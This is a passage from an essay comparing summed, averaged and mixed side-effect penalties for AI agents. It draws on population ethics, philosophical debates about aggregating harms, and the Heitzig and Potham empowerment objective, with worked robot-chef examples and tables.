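| 10^20 | 0.02 |

With the largest background, the average view gives the same answer as the total view. With the middle one, the loss worth accepting is still 5,000 times smaller, so the two views agree only if the background is large even compared with the future population. The result also depends on the background's average welfare, which Tarsney and Thomas admit is highly speculative.

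### Comparing populations with penalties

If we replace each person's welfare with each bystander's harm, separability and copying correspond to two of the tests in the previous section. A summed penalty passes the separability test, and an averaged penalty passes the copying test. The proof that no penalty can pass both tests and also rise with each new victim has the same structure as the proof for populations.

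But a bystander who enters the kitchen already existed outside it, so a designer can compare how well that student would do inside or outside without deciding whether existing is better than not existing. The designer can also list everyone who might come in and count them wherever they are. This isn't possible on the average view, because people who are never born have no welfare to include. If we gave them a welfare of 0 and divided by the number of possible people, the result would be the total view. An AI agent whose actions affected who is born would face the original problem, but a robot chef normally doesn't.

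A penalty also differs from the welfare measures used in population ethics because it counts losses rather than levels of welfare. A student who loses nothing adds zero to the penalty, however good or bad their life is. A summed penalty therefore gives the robot no reason to fill the kitchen with people. An averaged penalty can give it a reason if the designer divides by everyone present, because newcomers who lose little or nothing lower the average.

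The formulas by Alamdari and colleagues that use the value of the final state count levels rather than losses. Suppose four students each need 10 steps to cook, so each has a value of −10. If the robot could attract four more students who need only 2 steps, the average value would rise from −10 to −6 without helping anyone. The sum would fall from −40 to −48, so a robot that maximizes the sum would keep the newcomers out. If every student also earned 20 for a finished meal, the values would be 10 and 18, and the same robot would bring the newcomers in. In population ethics, zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad, but in reinforcement learning it depends on how the designer set the rewards, and moving it can reverse the robot's choice. Counting only losses avoids this, because adding the same amount to a student's value before and after the robot acts doesn't change the difference.

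The most important difference from population ethics is that an agent's penalty is weighed against a separate task reward. When the number of people is fixed, total and average views always rank outcomes the same way, but summing and averaging the penalty can still lead the agent to choose different actions, because averaging divides the harm to bystanders but not the task reward.

Suppose that putting back the salt makes the robot's user wait five steps, and that leaving it out makes each of 100 students lose one step. If we treat these steps as losses of welfare, the total loss is 5 if the robot puts the salt back and 100 if it doesn't. Averaged over all 101 people, the losses are 0.05 and 0.99. The robot should therefore put the salt back on both the total view and the average view. But an averaged penalty divides only the students' loss, so with a coefficient of 1 the robot compares the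 user's 5 steps with 100/100 = 1 and leaves the salt out. The average view is therefore no reason to choose an averaged penalty over a summed one here.

For the same reason, Tarsney and Thomas's result doesn't make the two penalties agree in a large crowd. If a million unaffected people join the example, the average losses become very small, but the loss from leaving the salt out is still 20 times the loss from putting it back. The averaged penalty shrinks only the students' side, so the harm counts as 0.0001 against 5 steps for the task.

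### Which objections apply to penalties

The repugnant conclusion is not an objection to a summed penalty. It depends on creating large numbers of people with slightly good lives, and a summed penalty doesn't reward the robot for doing that. Huemer's three worlds don't support a summed penalty either, because they are about whether to add new people. A summed penalty does allow many tiny losses to outweigh a large one, but those losses fall on people who already exist, so we can accept or reject that result whether or not we accept the repugnant conclusion.

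The sadistic conclusion doesn't apply in its original form because it requires some people to have positive welfare, and harms are never positive. Parfit's hell does have a counterpart because it involves only negative welfare. Suppose ten people in a hall each lose 10 steps, and the robot opens a door that lets in 100 others, who each lose 9. If the designer counts only whoever is in the hall, the average harm falls from 10 to about 9.1, while the total rises from 100 to 1,000. This is the same failure as the averaged penalty that falls when more people are harmed. If the designer had listed all 110 people beforehand, the average would have risen from about 0.9 to 9.1.

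The objection from Egyptology applies almost unchanged to averaged penalties, even when the list of agents is fixed. In the mail room, two agents lost access to the key because 20 others with no use for it were on the list. The objection is even stronger here than in population ethics. For a couple who follow the average view, the Egyptians' welfare at least affects whether their child's welfare would be above or below average. The averaging robot ignores how well the 20 agents are doing, and their number alone reduces the weight it gives to the two who need the key.

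Other people could take advantage of this. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that our galaxy follows the average view and a neighbouring one follows the total view. To make us act as the total view recommends, the neighbours could create an enormous number of creatures with welfare close to zero and send us proof. Our best choices on the average view would then be nearly the same as on the total view. An averaging agent would be much easier to manipulate in this way, and the manipulation would make it less careful. If the price-monitoring agent divided its harm by the number of registered users, for example, its owner could register thousands of idle accounts, and the agent would give less weight to each person whose service it slowed down.

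## Whether many small harms should add up

A summed penalty can make an agent give up a large benefit to spare many people a tiny harm each. Whether the agent should do this depends on whether we accept *aggregation*, which means combining different people's losses into one total.

Suppose a task is worth 100 to an agent's user and harms each of a million bystanders by 0.001. The careful action is to give up the task. The summed harm is 1,000 and the average harm is 0.001, so with a penalty weight of 1, an agent that sums harm gives up the task and one that averages it does the task. The break-even weight is 0.1 for the sum and 100,000 for the average.

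Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, distinguishes three positions. Under pure aggregation, we add up all losses, however small. Under anti-aggregation, we prevent the largest single loss, however many people face smaller ones. Under limited aggregation, we add up small losses in some cases but not in others.

### Comparing one loss at a time

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued that the numbers don't matter in themselves. He imagined six people who will die without a certain drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think we should save the five. In Taurek's view, David would do nothing wrong by taking the drug if it belonged to him. If told that five deaths are worse than one, David could ask, "Worse for whom?", because none of the five would suffer a greater loss than he would. Taurek would flip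 a coin to give everyone an even chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

Taurek took the same view of smaller losses. If many people each have a minor headache, nobody has a migraine. And if no single person could reasonably ask you to bear a severe pain to spare them a mild one, many such people together couldn't either. By the same reasoning, no bystander could reasonably ask the user to give up 100 to spare them a loss of 0.001, so a million bystanders couldn't. But Taurek denied that he was arguing for a rule that the greater individual loss must always take priority. On his view, the agent may do the task but doesn't have to.

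T. M. Scanlon's best-known example against adding up small harms comes from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes it in full. Equipment in a television station has fallen on Jones, who is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury won't get worse if we wait. Scanlon thought we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, *contractualism*, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Each person can object only on their own behalf, so the viewers can't add their complaints together.

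If the user's 100 is like Jones's pain and the 0.001 is like a viewer's interruption, the agent should do the task. But the comparison is imperfect because, as a reader commented on Bertram's post, Jones suffers a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit. In our case, the user would miss a benefit and the bystanders would suffer the harm, so some people who would rescue Jones may still want the agent to stop.

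### Small harms to the same people

Parfit defended counting small effects in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. In one of his examples, a thousand torturers each used to put one victim in severe pain by turning a switch a thousand times, though no single turn made a noticeable difference. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called them the Harmless Torturers and argued that they still act wrongly, because together they cause severe pain.

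He also gave an example with benefits. Many wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and an equal number of people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, and the water will be shared equally among the men. If there are a thousand of each, one donor's pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, or about ten drops. A donor who ignored such small benefits would see no reason to contribute, but if everyone contributes, each man gets a pint.

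These examples show that it is risky to judge actions one at a time, but they don't show that we should add up losses to different people. Each of Parfit's victims ends up in severe pain and can object on their own behalf. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, accepts this kind of adding up, which he calls *intrapersonal aggregation* because the small effects fall within one person's life.

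Suppose 100,000 agents each do a task like ours for a different user, and the same million bystanders bear the losses. If each bystander's losses add up, each loses 100, as much as each user gains. Yet an agent that compares its user's gain of 100 with one bystander's loss of 0.001 will always go ahead. If all million people own such an agent and use it once, each gains 100 from their own agent and loses about 1,000 to everyone else's. Everyone ends up about 900 worse off, so we can see that this is bad without adding up different people's losses.

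A summed penalty with a coefficient of 1 prevents this outcome, because each agent compares 100 with the 1,000 that everyone else loses. An averaged penalty with the same coefficient doesn't prevent it. People who reject aggregation could therefore still agree to use summed penalties if they take turns being the user. If one person is always the user, that person does better without the summed penalty, and the disagreement about aggregation returns.

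Scanlon's own solution is a shared norm. One person's pollution usually has trivial effects, but he thinks it is wrong because it violates an established practice that everyone needs. If no such practice exists, he argues, people must help establish one, not just do the right thing privately. For software agents, the norm might be a limit on how many queries each may send to a website. An agent could follow this limit without estimating how much each query harms anyone.

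A summed penalty needs that estimate, and an agent may round a tiny harm down to zero. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of someone who wears a device that delivers electric current at settings from 0 to 1,000. They get $10,000 for each step up and can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. At 1,000 they are in such pain that they would give back all the money to return to 0. Norcross argues that some of the steps must make a real difference, since the person isn't screaming at 0 but is at 1,000. An agent that records only noticeable harm would estimate the harm of each step at zero, so the sum would also be zero.

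### From headaches to lives

Norcross also argued for adding up losses to different people. He defended the claim that enough mild headaches are worse than one person's death. The opposite view can't rest on a general rule that anything worse than a headache is worse than any number of headaches, because that rule would make one mildly sprained ankle worse than billions of headaches. So enough headaches outweigh a sprain. In the same way, enough sprains outweigh a broken ankle, and so on through worse injuries up to death. If "worse than" is *transitive*, meaning that whatever is worse than a broken ankle is also worse than everything a broken ankle is worse than, and likewise for any other harm, then enough headaches outweigh a death.

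We can apply this argument to the million bystanders. Suppose 15 equal losses always outweigh one loss ten times the size of each. Then 15 losses of 10 outweigh the user's loss of 100, and so do 225 losses of 1. After five steps, 759,375 losses of 0.001 outweigh it, so a million such losses are also worse than the user's loss. The argument assumes only that 15 small losses are worse than one large one, so it works even if ten small losses are not exactly as bad as the large one.

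Someone who rejects the conclusion could say that one step in the chain fails because some loss is worse than any number of slightly smaller ones. Death is the most plausible candidate, but Norcross doubted that anyone could seriously think one death worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. It is even harder to defend the claim that a loss of 100 is worse than any number of losses of 10.

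The other option is to deny that "worse than" is transitive. Norcross illustrated the problem with this using a driver who can steer a runaway trolley so that it causes one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. If the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches are worse than the broken legs, and the death is worse than the headaches, then every choice is worse than one of the others. He also pointed out that raising a speed limit is sometimes reasonable, even though it causes a few deaths for the convenience of many drivers.

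Risk creates another difficulty for anti-aggregation. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argued that a ban on trading one person's serious harm against small benefits to many would rule out all action, because nearly everything people do puts others at some risk. One response is to multiply each possible harm by its probability before making any comparison. But suppose the 0.001 in our example is a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000. Each bystander's expected loss is tiny, so the agent does the task under this version of anti-aggregation. If the risks are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one person will lose 1,000, which is ten times what the user gains. Anti-aggregation therefore gives different answers depending on whether we compare the losses before or after we know who will suffer them, while the expected sum is 1,000 either way.

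Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, used a similar case against the view that no number of headaches can outweigh a death. He argued that most people think it better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five people on average. They also think it better for the five million to run that risk than for each of them to have a day-long headache. These judgments imply that one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

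### Adding only comparable losses

Many people want to add up losses in some cases only. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) starts from the common judgments that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but should save one person from death rather than any number of people from a very minor harm. Under Voorhoeve's rule, we help the side whose members have the greater total of *relevant* claims to help. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. A person's claim is stronger the more they have to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.

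Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, explained where the cut-off comes from. We should count a claim if we could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can understand why someone facing a lifetime in bed might put their claim ahead of another person's life, but not why someone with a headache would.

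In our example, the user's claim is 100,000 times as strong as each bystander's. Under Voorhoeve's rule, the bystanders' claims would almost certainly not count, so the agent would do the task. With a cut-off of one tenth (chosen only for illustration), only bystanders who lose 10 or more would count. Eleven people who lose 10 each could then stop the agent, but a million who lose 9.99 each could not.

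The rule can also make the choice between two groups depend on whether a third option is available. In one of Tomlin's examples, a rescuer can save 10 people from a severe impairment or 100 people from a mild one, and the 100 have the stronger claim in total. The rescuer then learns that they could instead save one person from death. Under the rule, mild impairments are too minor to count against a death, so the rescuer should now save the 10, although nothing has changed for either group. Voorhoeve replied that it would be disrespectful to let someone die in order to prevent mild impairments, but not in order to prevent severe ones.

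Tomlin found a problem that this reply doesn't solve. Suppose a lifeboat is on its way to the 100 people when the crew learns that someone else in that group is dying. If a claim counts only when it is close in strength to the strongest claim in the whole situation, the 100 mild impairments no longer count. The 10 severe impairments outweigh one death, so the crew should turn around, even though the group they are leaving now needs more help than before. We could instead compare each claim only with the strongest claim on the other side, but then the same mild impairment might count for one group and not for the other. Tomlin tried two further versions, found problems with both, and suspected that no version would work.

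For an agent with a single user, the lifeboat problem doesn't arise, because an extra victim never makes the agent less careful. If the cut-off is one tenth and the task is worth 100 to the user, every loss of 10 or more counts. That minimum of 10 can rise only if some bystander stands to lose more than 100, and that loss alone is enough to stop the agent.

The problem returns when a task serves several people. Suppose ten users gain 10 each and 150 bystanders lose 1 each. The bystanders' losses just pass the cut-off and add up to 150, which outweighs the users' 100, so the agent gives up the task. Now suppose the task would also cause another bystander to lose 50. If we compare every claim with the strongest one in the situation, the cut-off rises to 5 and the 150 smaller losses no longer count. The users' 100 outweighs the remaining 50, so the additional harm leads the agent to do the task.

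Philosophers are still working on the view. Mann (2020) defended it against Tomlin in *The Relevance View*, and Mann (2026) develops that defence further in a thesis. Liao and Lim (2024) propose a threshold-based version in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*.

### Why averaging is different from refusing to add

In our example, an averaging agent and an agent that follows anti-aggregation both do the task, because everyone loses the same amount and the average therefore equals each person's loss. When the losses differ, the two agents can act differently, as the table shows. The penalties have a coefficient of 1, and the last column uses the cut-off of one tenth.

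| Gains and losses | Summed penalty | Averaged penalty | Anti-aggregation | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user gains 100, a million bystanders lose 0.001 each | Give up | Do | Do | Do |
| One user gains 100, one bystander in a million loses 500 | Give up | Do | Give up | Give up |
| One user gains 100, a million bystanders lose 50 each | Give up | Do | Do | Give up |
| A million users gain 0.0001 each, a million bystanders lose 0.001 each | Give up | Do | Give up | Give up |

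In the second row, averaging turns a loss of 500 into a penalty of 0.0005. The one bystander would have to lose more than 100 million before the averaging agent gave up the task. Anti-aggregation is meant to protect people like this bystander and Jones, whose large losses might disappear among the small interests of a crowd. Taurek objected to adding harms because nobody suffers the total. His objection also applies to averaging, since one person here loses 500, the others lose nothing, and nobody loses 0.0005.

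A designer who thinks that tiny losses should never outweigh a large one has no reason to choose an average. They could instead limit the harm to any one person, or count only losses above a cut-off.

### Whose interest the task reward represents

If the task reward represents one user's interest, a summed penalty with a coefficient of 1 gives that user the same weight as each bystander. If the penalty is instead averaged over a million bystanders, each has a millionth of the user's weight, so the user counts as much as all the bystanders together.

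But a task may serve many people, as in the last row of the table, where a million users gain 0.0001 each. The task is still worth 100 in total, so both penalties lead to the same decisions as in the first row. The answer changes under the other two positions, because no user now has a large claim and each bystander loses ten times what a user gains. The averaging agent does the task only because, as in the salt example, its penalty divides the bystanders' losses but not the users' gains.

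Adding up the users' gains can also lead an agent to harm a bystander, whether the penalty is summed or averaged. Suppose an agent runs the transmitter, a million viewers each gain 0.001 from the next fifteen minutes, and Jones, the only bystander, loses 100. The viewers' gains add up to a task reward of 1,000. With one bystander, the summed and averaged penalties are both 100, so the agent keeps broadcasting. To protect Jones, the designer would have to change how the agent counts the viewers' gains.

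### Whether an assigned task justifies favouring the user

A designer might want the user to count for more than each bystander. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler argued that morality permits people to give their own interests more weight than other people's, up to some limit. If M is the largest permitted weight, someone may pursue a gain of 100 that does others 1,000 of harm in total as long as M is at least 10. This is equivalent to a summed penalty with a caring coefficient of 1/M. An averaged penalty with a coefficient of 1 makes M equal to the number of bystanders, which is a million in our example. Scheffler's M doesn't grow with the number of bystanders.

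Scheffler justified the permission on the grounds that people have their own projects and commitments, which matter far more to them than they would to an impartial observer. A reward that a designer assigns to an agent is not such a project, because the designer could have assigned a different one. If the agent can claim the permission at all, it has to do so on the user's behalf.

Taurek and Parfit also disagreed about whether one person can act on a permission that someone else has. Suppose we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Taurek thought that if the second stranger could permissibly save their own arm, we could save it for them. Parfit (1978) rejected this argument in *Innumerate Ethics*. He argued that the second stranger may favour the arm because it is their own, and that this reason doesn't apply to us.

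An agent working for a user is more like someone running an errand than a bystander choosing between strangers, so it seems reasonable to let it do what the user could permissibly do in person. But then only the user's own interest can get the extra weight. If 60 of the task's 100 points are a bonus the designer added to speed up training, only 40 represent a gain to the user. With M = 10, those 40 points count as 400, which is less than the bystanders' 1,000.

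Scanlon explains the limits on what we owe others partly by how burdensome a principle would be to live under. Helping someone once may be easy, but a duty to help every time could take over a person's life. This argument applies to agents only where the user bears the burden. If the robot chef can wipe a hundred chairs while its user is asleep, the work burdens nobody, and the user's permission gives the robot no reason to skip it.

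Who owns the agent also matters. Taurek thought that the captain of a public rescue ship may have a duty to save the larger group, because the ship belongs to everyone. The owners could have agreed to this policy in advance, since it gives each of them the best chance of rescue if nobody knows where they will be. Students who buy a kitchen robot together could likewise agree that it should save as many steps as possible in total. But Taurek added that the argument fails if some people already know they will be in the smaller group. Two short students who can't reach the top shelf would know this from the start and could reasonably ask for a different rule.

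Finally, someone may be permitted to keep a thing without being permitted to take it from someone else. Taurek thought David could keep his own drug, but the five would be murderers if they took it from him by force. A side effect is a harm the agent causes, so a user who is permitted to refuse to give up 100 to help a stranger may still not be entitled to gain 100 by making a stranger lose 500.

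## Rules between summing and averaging, and rules that combine them

A summed penalty lets a large enough crowd outweigh any task, while an averaged one can shrink a serious harm to one person to almost nothing. A designer who wants neither result can divide the total harm H by a power of the number of bystanders n, which gives the penalty

aH/n^p

This is the sum when the exponent p is 0 and the average when p is 1. The table shows the penalty for three exponents when the caring coefficient a is 1. In the table, widespread harm means that everyone loses 1, and local harm means that one person loses 1 and the others lose nothing.

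| Exponent | Widespread, n = 1 | Widespread, n = 100 | Widespread, n = 10,000 | Local, n = 1 | Local, n = 100 | Local, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (sum) | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| p = 1 (average) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

With p = 0.5, a hundred times as many victims make the penalty for widespread harm ten times as large. In the salt example, the robot chef puts the salt back if there are more than 5 students under a sum, and more than 25 with p = 0.5. This threshold rises steeply as p approaches 1, reaching about 9.8 million students at p = 0.9.

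Any exponent above 0 dilutes local harm. In the example with two short students and a top shelf, the break-even weight with p = 0.5 is 1 in the flat with 4 students and about 3.2 in the hall with 40. A robot with a weight of 3 would therefore use the top shelf in the hall, as an averaging robot does.

The exponent p is useful to a designer who has firm views about how many steps the robot should take to spare crowds of two different sizes. Suppose it should take up to 5 steps to save each of 4 students in the kitchen one step, and up to 50 to do the same for 400 students in the canteen. The limit is 10 times as high for a crowd 100 times as large, so p must be 0.5, and the coefficient is 2.5. These choices also mean that the robot will take up to 1.25 steps to save just one of the students in the kitchen a step, but only 0.125 for one in the canteen, which the designer may never have considered.

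Another compromise is to add a summed penalty to an averaged one. With a coefficient of 0.1 on the sum and 0.9 on the average, one person's loss of 1 gives a penalty of 1 if that person is the only bystander, 0.109 in a crowd of 100 and just over 0.1 in a crowd of 10,000. The penalty stays above 0.1 because the summed part doesn't shrink as the crowd grows. But the penalty for widespread harm grows almost in proportion to the crowd, reaching about 1,001 when 10,000 people each lose 1. In a large crowd, this mixture is practically a summed penalty with a coefficient of 0.1.

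These compromises fail both the test with unaffected people and the copying test. With p = 0.5, doubling the crowd by adding unaffected people lowers the penalty by 29%, and doubling it by adding a copy of everyone raises the penalty by 41%.

The penalty can also fall as total harm rises, if the agent's own action brings in more people. Suppose ten people each lose 10, so the penalty with p = 0.5 is 31.6. If an eleventh person comes in and loses 4, the total harm rises from 100 to 104 but the penalty falls to 31.4. A newcomer lowers the penalty whenever they lose less than roughly p times the average loss, so a smaller p makes this failure rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

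### Giving extra people less weight

Population ethics has compromises of the same form. The philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed in 1983 that an additional person adds more value to a small population than to a large one, and in 1989 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng described a theory of this kind, which he called Theory X′. In such *number-discounting* theories, the value of a population is

average welfare × f(n)

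where f rises with the number of people, but more and more slowly. If f(n) were n, this would be the total view, and if f(n) were constant, it would be the average view. Dividing a total by n^p is the same as multiplying the average by n^(1 − p), so the exponents between 0 and 1 belong to this family.

These theories aim to avoid the repugnant conclusion without treating numbers as irrelevant, which requires f to have an upper bound. On the total view, ten people with a welfare of 10 are worse than any population of more than 500 people with a welfare of 0.2. With p = 0.5, the threshold rises to 25,000, but a large enough population of barely good lives is still better. If f(n) is instead 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ..., with one term for each person, it never exceeds 100. The ten good lives then have a value of about 96, while any number of lives at 0.2 has a value of at most 20.

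Arrhenius showed that theories of this kind also imply the sadistic conclusion, that adding one person with negative welfare can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living. Suppose 500 people have a welfare of 10 each. With the same f, their value is about 993. Adding one person with a welfare of −1 lowers it to about 991, while adding 500 people with a welfare of 1 lowers it to about 550. This happens because the theory is practically the average view once f is close to its ceiling.

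In a penalty, the corresponding drawback is dilution. With a ceiling of 100, widespread harm never counts for more than 100 times the harm to one person, which keeps ever larger crowds from outweighing the task. But in a crowd of 10,000, a loss to one person then counts for only a hundredth of what it would if that person were alone.

A designer can avoid this by discounting the total harm instead of the head count, for example by taking its square root. If 100 people lose 1 each, the penalty is 10. If one person loses 1, the penalty is 1 however many others are present. More harm always raises the penalty, but each additional victim counts for less. The first person who loses 1 adds 1 to the penalty, and the hundred-and-first adds about 0.05. An agent that can't avoid harming 100 people then has little reason to avoid harming one more, which is a milder form of the fault that Krakovna and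 colleagues found in penalties for irreversible actions.

### An objective based on people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a rule for groups that ranks outcomes in the same order as a sum, but the agent's preference between two outcomes can weaken as the group grows. Their agent has no task reward and tries to keep people able to pursue whatever goals they might have, without guessing which goals those are.

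The agent starts with one person, h, and a list of goals that the person might have. For each goal g it estimates C_g, the probability that the person will attain it, discounted for delay. The person's power in bits is

I_h = log2(Σ C_g^ζ)

where the sum runs over the goals and ζ is a number above 1. Someone who can choose for certain between k goals has log2 k bits of power, which is 0 bits with one option, 1 bit with two and 3 bits with eight.

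The exponent ζ makes reliable options count for more. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. With ζ = 2, the certain outcomes give 1 + 1 = 2, or 1 bit. With the coin tosses, each of four outcomes can be reached with probability 1/2, which gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits.

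Since C_g always lies between 0 and 1, nobody can dominate the result by having rewards on a larger scale. The list of goals can still distort the result because, as Heitzig and Potham point out, it may split some goals into many more variants than others. Like empowerment, the measure also counts options regardless of how much they matter.

The power of the whole group is

P = −log2(Σ 2^(−ξ I_h))

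where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the agent dislikes inequality. The formula is easier to follow with ξ = 1. Let a person's *shortfall* be 1 divided by the number of goals they can choose between, so that it is 1 for someone with no choice, 1/2 for someone with two options and 1/8 for someone with eight. The formula adds up the shortfalls, takes the logarithm and reverses the sign. P therefore rises whenever the total shortfall falls.

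Heitzig and Potham arrived at this formula from a list of axioms. Four of them bear on the choice between a sum and an average:

- *Anonymity* makes P depend on how many people have each level of power, and not on who they are.
- *Independence* is separability, applied to power instead of welfare.
- *Inequality aversion* makes P rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. If one person has 3 bits and another has 1, their shortfalls add up to 0.625. If both have 2 bits, the total is 0.5.
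- *Disempowerment focus* requires that adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged. Such a person has a shortfall of zero.

The last axiom rules out dividing by the number of people, because with an average shortfall, the arrival of an all-powerful person would count as an improvement even if nobody else gained anything. Heitzig and Potham proved that these axioms and a few others determine the formula except for the choice of ξ and the unit of measurement.

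The formula also implies that adding anyone with finite power lowers P. If ten people have 1 bit each, an eleventh with 1 bit lowers P by 0.138, and an eleventh with 10 bits lowers it by 0.0003. This causes no problem while the list of people stays fixed. But if a designer added people to the list at birth and removed them at death, every birth would lower P and every death would raise it. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics, and with who counts as human, in very large settings.

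### A sum whose influence shrinks

Suppose everyone in a group of n people has 1 bit of power, and an action takes away one person's only choice, leaving that person with 0 bits. With ξ = 1, the total shortfall rises from n/2 to (n + 1)/2, a factor of 1 + 1/n. P falls by 1 bit if the person is alone, but by only 0.014 bits in a group of 100.

The size of the fall matters because the agent doesn't always take the best action. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term group power that the agent expects after the action and β is a softness parameter. A lower β makes the choice more random. In a single-step choice, Q equals P if the parameters η, for inequality over time, and ρ, for uncertainty, are both 1. With β = 10, the odds against the harmful action are then (1 + 1/n)^10 to 1. The odds in the table are calculated from this formula, and Heitzig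 and Potham did not report them.

| People | Fall in P if one person loses their choice | Odds against doing it | Fall in P if everyone does | Odds against doing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.138 | 2.6 to 1 | 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 1.1 to 1 | 1 | 1,024 to 1 |

In a group of 100, the agent would take away one person's only choice about 48% of the time, even though doing so benefits nobody. As with an averaged penalty, the response to widespread harm stays constant as the group grows, while the response to local harm is diluted.

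Unlike in an average, the dilution depends on how powerful the other people are. If the victim shares the world with 100 people who have 10 bits each, the odds are about 437 to 1, but if those 100 people have no choices, the odds fall to 1.05 to 1. One person's loss therefore affects the agent least where most people are already powerless.

An agent that always took the best action would never do this harm, because the rule ranks actions as a sum would and there is no task reward to outweigh the harm. But Heitzig and Potham deliberately keep β finite, since an agent that fully maximises an imperfect measure of power may damage whatever the measure leaves out. Restoring odds of 1,024 to 1 in a group of 100 would take a β of about 700, which would remove most of the protection against that damage.

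Heitzig and Potham wanted the agent's choices to stay the same if a delay makes everyone's goals harder to attain by the same factor. Ratios between total shortfalls don't change in that case, so the agent uses them to compare actions. This causes the dilution, because a ratio measures new harm relative to the shortfall that already exists. The 2025 version has no logarithm in its group formula, but its agent also compares ratios, so it has the same dilution. Turner and colleagues made a similar trade-off when they divided their penalty by the agent's total ability.

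No experiment has shown this dilution in practice. The 2025 paper's learning experiment could not test for it, because the robot shared a small grid with only one simulated human, who was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

### How far a person's last choice is safe

Heitzig and Potham chose a strong aversion to inequality partly to protect a person's last remaining choice. They proved that raising k other people from 1 bit to any level can't make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 if k is at most 2^ξ − 1.

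With ξ = 1, this protects the person against gains to one other person, but not to two. If three people have 1 bit each, the total shortfall is 1.5. If one of them drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the total falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the change counts as an improvement. Protecting the person against gains to ten others requires a ξ of about 3.5, and against gains to a million others, about 20.

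In a large group, the gains can also be tiny. If a million other people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, a gain of about 1.5 millionths of a bit for each of them offsets one person's loss of their only choice. The objective penalizes inequality, but it still allows exchanges that opponents of aggregation reject.

Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could use group power as a constraint while the agent assists a particular user. The agent could then do only what it doesn't expect to reduce group power in the long run. This would remove the dilution, since any loss that isn't offset would break the constraint, however large the group. It would not protect individuals, because other people's gains could still offset one person's loss.

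### Counting only the worst-off

As ξ grows, the person with the least power accounts for a growing share of the total shortfall. In the limit, only that person counts. Equation 3 of *Be Considerate* also uses this *worst-off rule*.

The closest equivalent in a side-effect penalty is a times the largest loss any one person suffers. Adding unaffected people never lowers this penalty, and neither does adding a minor harm to a major one. But the penalty doesn't depend on the number of victims. If the robot leaves the salt out, the penalty is 1 whether one student or 10,000 students need an extra step. Once an action makes one person lose 10, making everyone else lose 10 as well adds nothing to the penalty.

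This insensitivity is worse if the rule is based on how well off people are instead of how much they lose, as Equation 3 is. Suppose one student needs 30 steps to cook whatever the robot does, and 99 others need 10. The robot could add up to 20 steps for each of the 99 without changing the lowest value.

One repair is to use the sum to break ties between actions with the same worst result. This would work for an agent that cared only about bystanders, but it does little for an agent with a task, because exact ties are rare when the agent also counts its own steps.

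### A limit for each person and a sum for everyone

A designer can instead use one rule to protect individuals and another to account for how many people are harmed. The agent first rejects every action that would make anyone lose more than a fixed limit B. It then chooses the remaining action that minimizes its own cost plus a summed penalty.

Suppose the robot chef has to put down a heavy crate in a hall with 100 students. If it leaves the crate where it stands, the crate blocks one student's cupboard, and that student loses 30 steps. If it spends 2 steps pushing the crate into the doorway, all 100 students lose one step each. If it spends 10 steps carrying the crate to the storeroom, it harms nobody. The table adds the robot's steps to each penalty, with a coefficient of 0.2.

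| Where the crate goes | Summed penalty | Averaged penalty | Largest loss | Summed penalty with a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 6 | 0.06 | 6 | not allowed |
| Doorway | 22 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Storeroom | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Choice | Cupboard | Cupboard | Doorway | Storeroom |

Only the last rule leads the robot to carry the crate away. The limit keeps it from placing the whole burden on one student, and the sum keeps it from spreading a larger total burden over everybody.

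However, the limit ignores how many people are harmed to keep one person within it. Under a limit of 10, if the only alternative to making one student lose 11 steps is to make 1,000 students lose 9 each, the robot has to cause a total loss of 9,000. The limit also treats nearly equal losses very differently, since a loss of 10 is open to trade-offs but a loss of 10.1 is forbidden. If every available action breaks the limit, the designer needs another rule for choosing among them. The result also depends on how people are grouped, since a household whose two members each lose 6 would exceed the limit if counted as a single entry.

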